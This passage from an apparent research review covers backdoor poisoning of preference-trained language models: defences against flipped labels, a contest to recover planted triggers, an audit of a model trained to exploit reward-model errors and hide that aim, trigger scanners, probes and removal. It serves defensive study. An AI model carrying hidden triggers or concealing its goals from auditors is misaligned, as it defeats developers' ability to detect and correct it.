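| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best of these methods against random flips and the worst against both attacks. Trimming did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the attack aimed at a chosen policy, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, discarded many honest ones and did slightly worse than no defence. The penalty provided most of the protection there. An older method called WDPO, designed for changes in whose preferences the data represent, did better still, at 0.103.

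Lower poisoning rates are more realistic, and at those rates the defence can do more harm than the attack. On a sample of Anthropic's data with 5% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO produced a policy 0.015 from the clean one, while trimming with the penalty produced one 0.039 away, though the two distances were measured slightly differently. The pairs with the largest s_i are those whose two answers differ most, and they may include many of the clearest comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer, which a developer would want to keep.

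The policies in these experiments were weighted sums of features from a small, frozen text model, apart from some early tests with a tiny neural network. None of the experiments trained a full language model or tested a trigger. The guarantee doesn't cover real language models, where the shift caused by flipping a label isn't fixed. The KL divergence measures only how different a policy is, not how harmful it is. A policy with a backdoor could be very close to the clean one on ordinary prompts.

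### Searching a finished model

Anyone who downloads someone else's model has no labels to check. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in such models. The organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2 7B with RLHF, using Rando and Tramèr's attack with a different trigger for each copy. For each model, contestants had to find a short string that, when added to any question, made the answer as harmful as possible.

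A clean reward model scored the answers, and the organisers added up the five models' average scores. The total was 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, the next two reached −29.7 and −20.4, and seven entries were below zero.

The top two teams compared the models with one another to find the triggers. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for the trigger's tokens. The teams therefore looked for tokens whose numbers had changed unusually in one model but not in the others. For four of the models, this reduced about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

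Real auditors would rarely have as much help as the contestants, who knew that every model had a backdoor and roughly how long the trigger was. The organisers also hinted that some triggers were readable English. Contestants could examine the models' weights and use a clean reward model. To make the backdoors strong, the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor first appeared. The organisers point out that auditors are unlikely to have several matching models trained on differently poisoned data. The third-placed team didn't depend on comparing such models, but its string for one of the models barely worked.

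Finding a harmful string also doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. Similar searches can find strings that jailbreak unpoisoned models.

An audit that Anthropic ran in 2025 was closer to the problem of unknown corruption, because the auditors knew there was something to find but not what kind of behaviour to look for. Researchers had trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and failed to discover it.

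Newer scanners try to find a trigger without any prior information about it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of one such scanner, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack. Models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples. It then looks for strings that recur in them and ranks these by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the internal process that relates tokens to one another. It detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same text, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models tested with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies between answers.

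Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. If the true rate were 5% and one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 15% of alarms would be real. A jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer to every request, so it is more like the insecure-code backdoor than the fixed-text one. PPO may leave even less for the scanner to detect, because the policy never trains on the poisoned answers themselves.

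*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a scanner that can find prompts related to a backdoor's trigger. On a rebuilt sleeper agent, its top-ranked group of phrases was about deployment, close to the real trigger. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from Shakespeare, it flagged role-play as an archaic character. None of the prompts it found set off either backdoor, so an auditor who tried them and saw normal answers might wrongly clear the model. An auditor could also easily dismiss the role-play clue, because role-play is a common way to jailbreak ordinary models.

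Inputs that nearly match a trigger sometimes have part of its effect. When Fu and colleagues reworded their trigger in six ways, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness fell by between 2 and 19 points, compared with 48 for the exact wording. A search for the trigger could use these partial effects, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker may train the model to ignore near matches.

Developers can also monitor the model while people use it. The same paper reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They ranked a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, and some worked without any examples of the trigger. The developer doesn't have to find the trigger in advance but must run the probe on every conversation. The evidence comes from backdoors that researchers built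 deliberately, and a few hundred bad labels may not leave such a clear signal.

Removing a known backdoor is comparatively easy. Fu and colleagues' poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 test answers. After further training on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers, it mentioned him in 18. Training against the poisoned answers reduced the count to zero, which may be an overcorrection, since a clean model mentioned him 36 times. The first method requires the trigger and the second requires the poisoned records, so a developer can't use either until someone has found the attack.
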